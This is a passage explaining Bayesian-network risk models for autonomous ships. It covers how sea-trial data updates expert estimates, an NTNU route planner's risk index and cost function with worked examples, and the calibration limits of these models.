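An analyst can tell which row applies from a range, but not from a single converted probability. The first view corresponds to a 95% range of about 0.0005 to 0.07, and the second to about 0.009 to 0.033. If Li and colleagues had asked respondents for ranges, an analyst could have worked out how much weight to give the panel. Without ranges, the analyst has to choose the weight, and that choice determines how fast experience at sea can correct the experts' estimate.

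With the same calculation, data outweighs expert estimates much sooner for the causes of collisions than for collisions themselves. Suppose experts believe that a ship's sensors miss 2% of the vessels they should detect, and a trial then records 8 misses in 1,000 encounters. If the experts' estimate is given the weight of 50 encounters, the new estimate is (1 + 8)/(50 + 1,000), or 0.9%. If it is given the weight of 500, the new estimate is (10 + 8)/(500 + 1,000), or 1.2%. The experts' confidence now makes little difference, and a single ship could collect this evidence within about a year.

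Sea trials can best replace expert estimates of frequent events low in the network, such as missed detections and late handovers. A long record without collisions would lower the overall collision estimate, but it would not show which of the 2024 model's 69 priors and links had been too high.

### Networks that steer the ship

The models described so far help people judge a ship before or between voyages. Researchers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology have also built Bayesian networks for use on board, where the estimated risk helps choose the route. Gezer and colleagues' planner grows a tree of possible paths from the ship's position by adding random points. For each stretch between points, it uses the network to estimate the risk of passing there on that heading and at that time.

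The network uses measurements as evidence. The software calculates the water depth, the distance to the shore and how close another vessel will come, then sorts each value into one of five equal bins. For the closest approach, the bins cover 0 to 100 metres, so a predicted 30 metres falls in the 20 to 40 metre bin. The network then gives the probability of each of five severity levels, for a collision and for a grounding.

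To get a single number, the researchers give the levels weights of 0, 4, 16, 64 and 256 and divide the expected weight by 256. If a collision would be negligible with probability 0.90, marginal with 0.05, moderate with 0.03, critical with 0.01 and catastrophic with 0.01, the index is

(0.05 × 4 + 0.03 × 16 + 0.01 × 64 + 0.01 × 256) / 256 = 0.015

A grounding index of 0.05 at the same point would raise the combined index to 1 − (1 − 0.015) × (1 − 0.05) = 0.064.

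The index affects the route in two ways. First, it adds to the cost of a path:

cost = 0.1 × length + 90 × length × average index + a penalty for turning

A straight 100-metre stretch with an average index of 0.02 scores 10 + 180 = 190. A 150-metre detour with an average index of 0.01 scores 15 + 135 = 150, plus a penalty for its turns. The planner prefers the lower-scoring path, so it takes the detour if the turns are gentle. It also rejects any stretch where the index exceeds 0.15 at a sampled point, however low the path's score.

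The 0.15 limit is a setting of the planner, not a real probability. The researchers did not calibrate the network to accident data, and they use its values only to compare one place with another. If the values were real probabilities, the planner would accept a point with a 14% chance of a catastrophic outcome, which includes loss of life, and an 86% chance of a negligible one.

In a simulation, the planner chose a route for a 36-metre ship entering the Norwegian harbour of Kristiansund and changed it as another vessel moved through the area. Each risk calculation took about 0.19 milliseconds, so the planner could make roughly 88,000 in the 16.7 seconds available for a new plan. It also stores the network's full output at each point, which would let a shore operator see whether a collision or a grounding risk had ruled out a route. However, the other vessels kept a constant course and speed.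 The planner also does not include the collision rules, so it may pass a ship on the forbidden side.

An earlier study from the same group, *Risk-Aware Obstacle Avoidance Algorithm for Real-Time Applications*, measured the trade-off between distance and risk. The researchers ran 50 simulated trials for each of several weights on distance, where a low weight makes the planner more cautious:

| Weight on distance | Average path length | Average probability of a hazardous event | Highest in any trial |
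|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 141.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 118.1 | 0.041 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 115.0 | 0.054 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 111.4 | 0.094 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | 109.0 | 0.154 | 0.51 |

Lowering the weight from 0.9 to 0.3 made the path 8% longer and cut the average probability by 73%. But in at least one of the 50 trials, the planner still chose a path with a probability of 0.50. The later planner has a hard limit, which this version lacks, and it would guard against such cases by ruling out dangerous stretches.

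The researchers scored the paths with the same network that had guided the planner. The lower figures therefore show that the planner follows the network, but a ship would be safer only if the network's tables were roughly right. At the lowest weight, the probability was exactly zero in all 50 trials, which suggests that the tables are not accurate in absolute terms.

The values in those tables still come from judgement. Gezer and colleagues set the weights and variances of their ranked nodes themselves, and suggest a structured study of expert opinion as a next step. The network cannot express how uncertain these values are, which matters more when software acts on the result. If other reasonable weights would put a point's index anywhere between 0.08 and 0.18, a planner that receives only 0.12 may accept a stretch that could be over the limit. A planner that received the range could compare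 its upper end with the limit.

Such a network would also be easier to check if it ran on board, because a ship meets other vessels every day. Engineers could test part of it without waiting for a collision by adding a node for whether another vessel will come within 100 metres and logging the network's forecast before each encounter. If vessels came that close in about 10% of the encounters where the network gave a probability of 10%, this part of it would be well calibrated.
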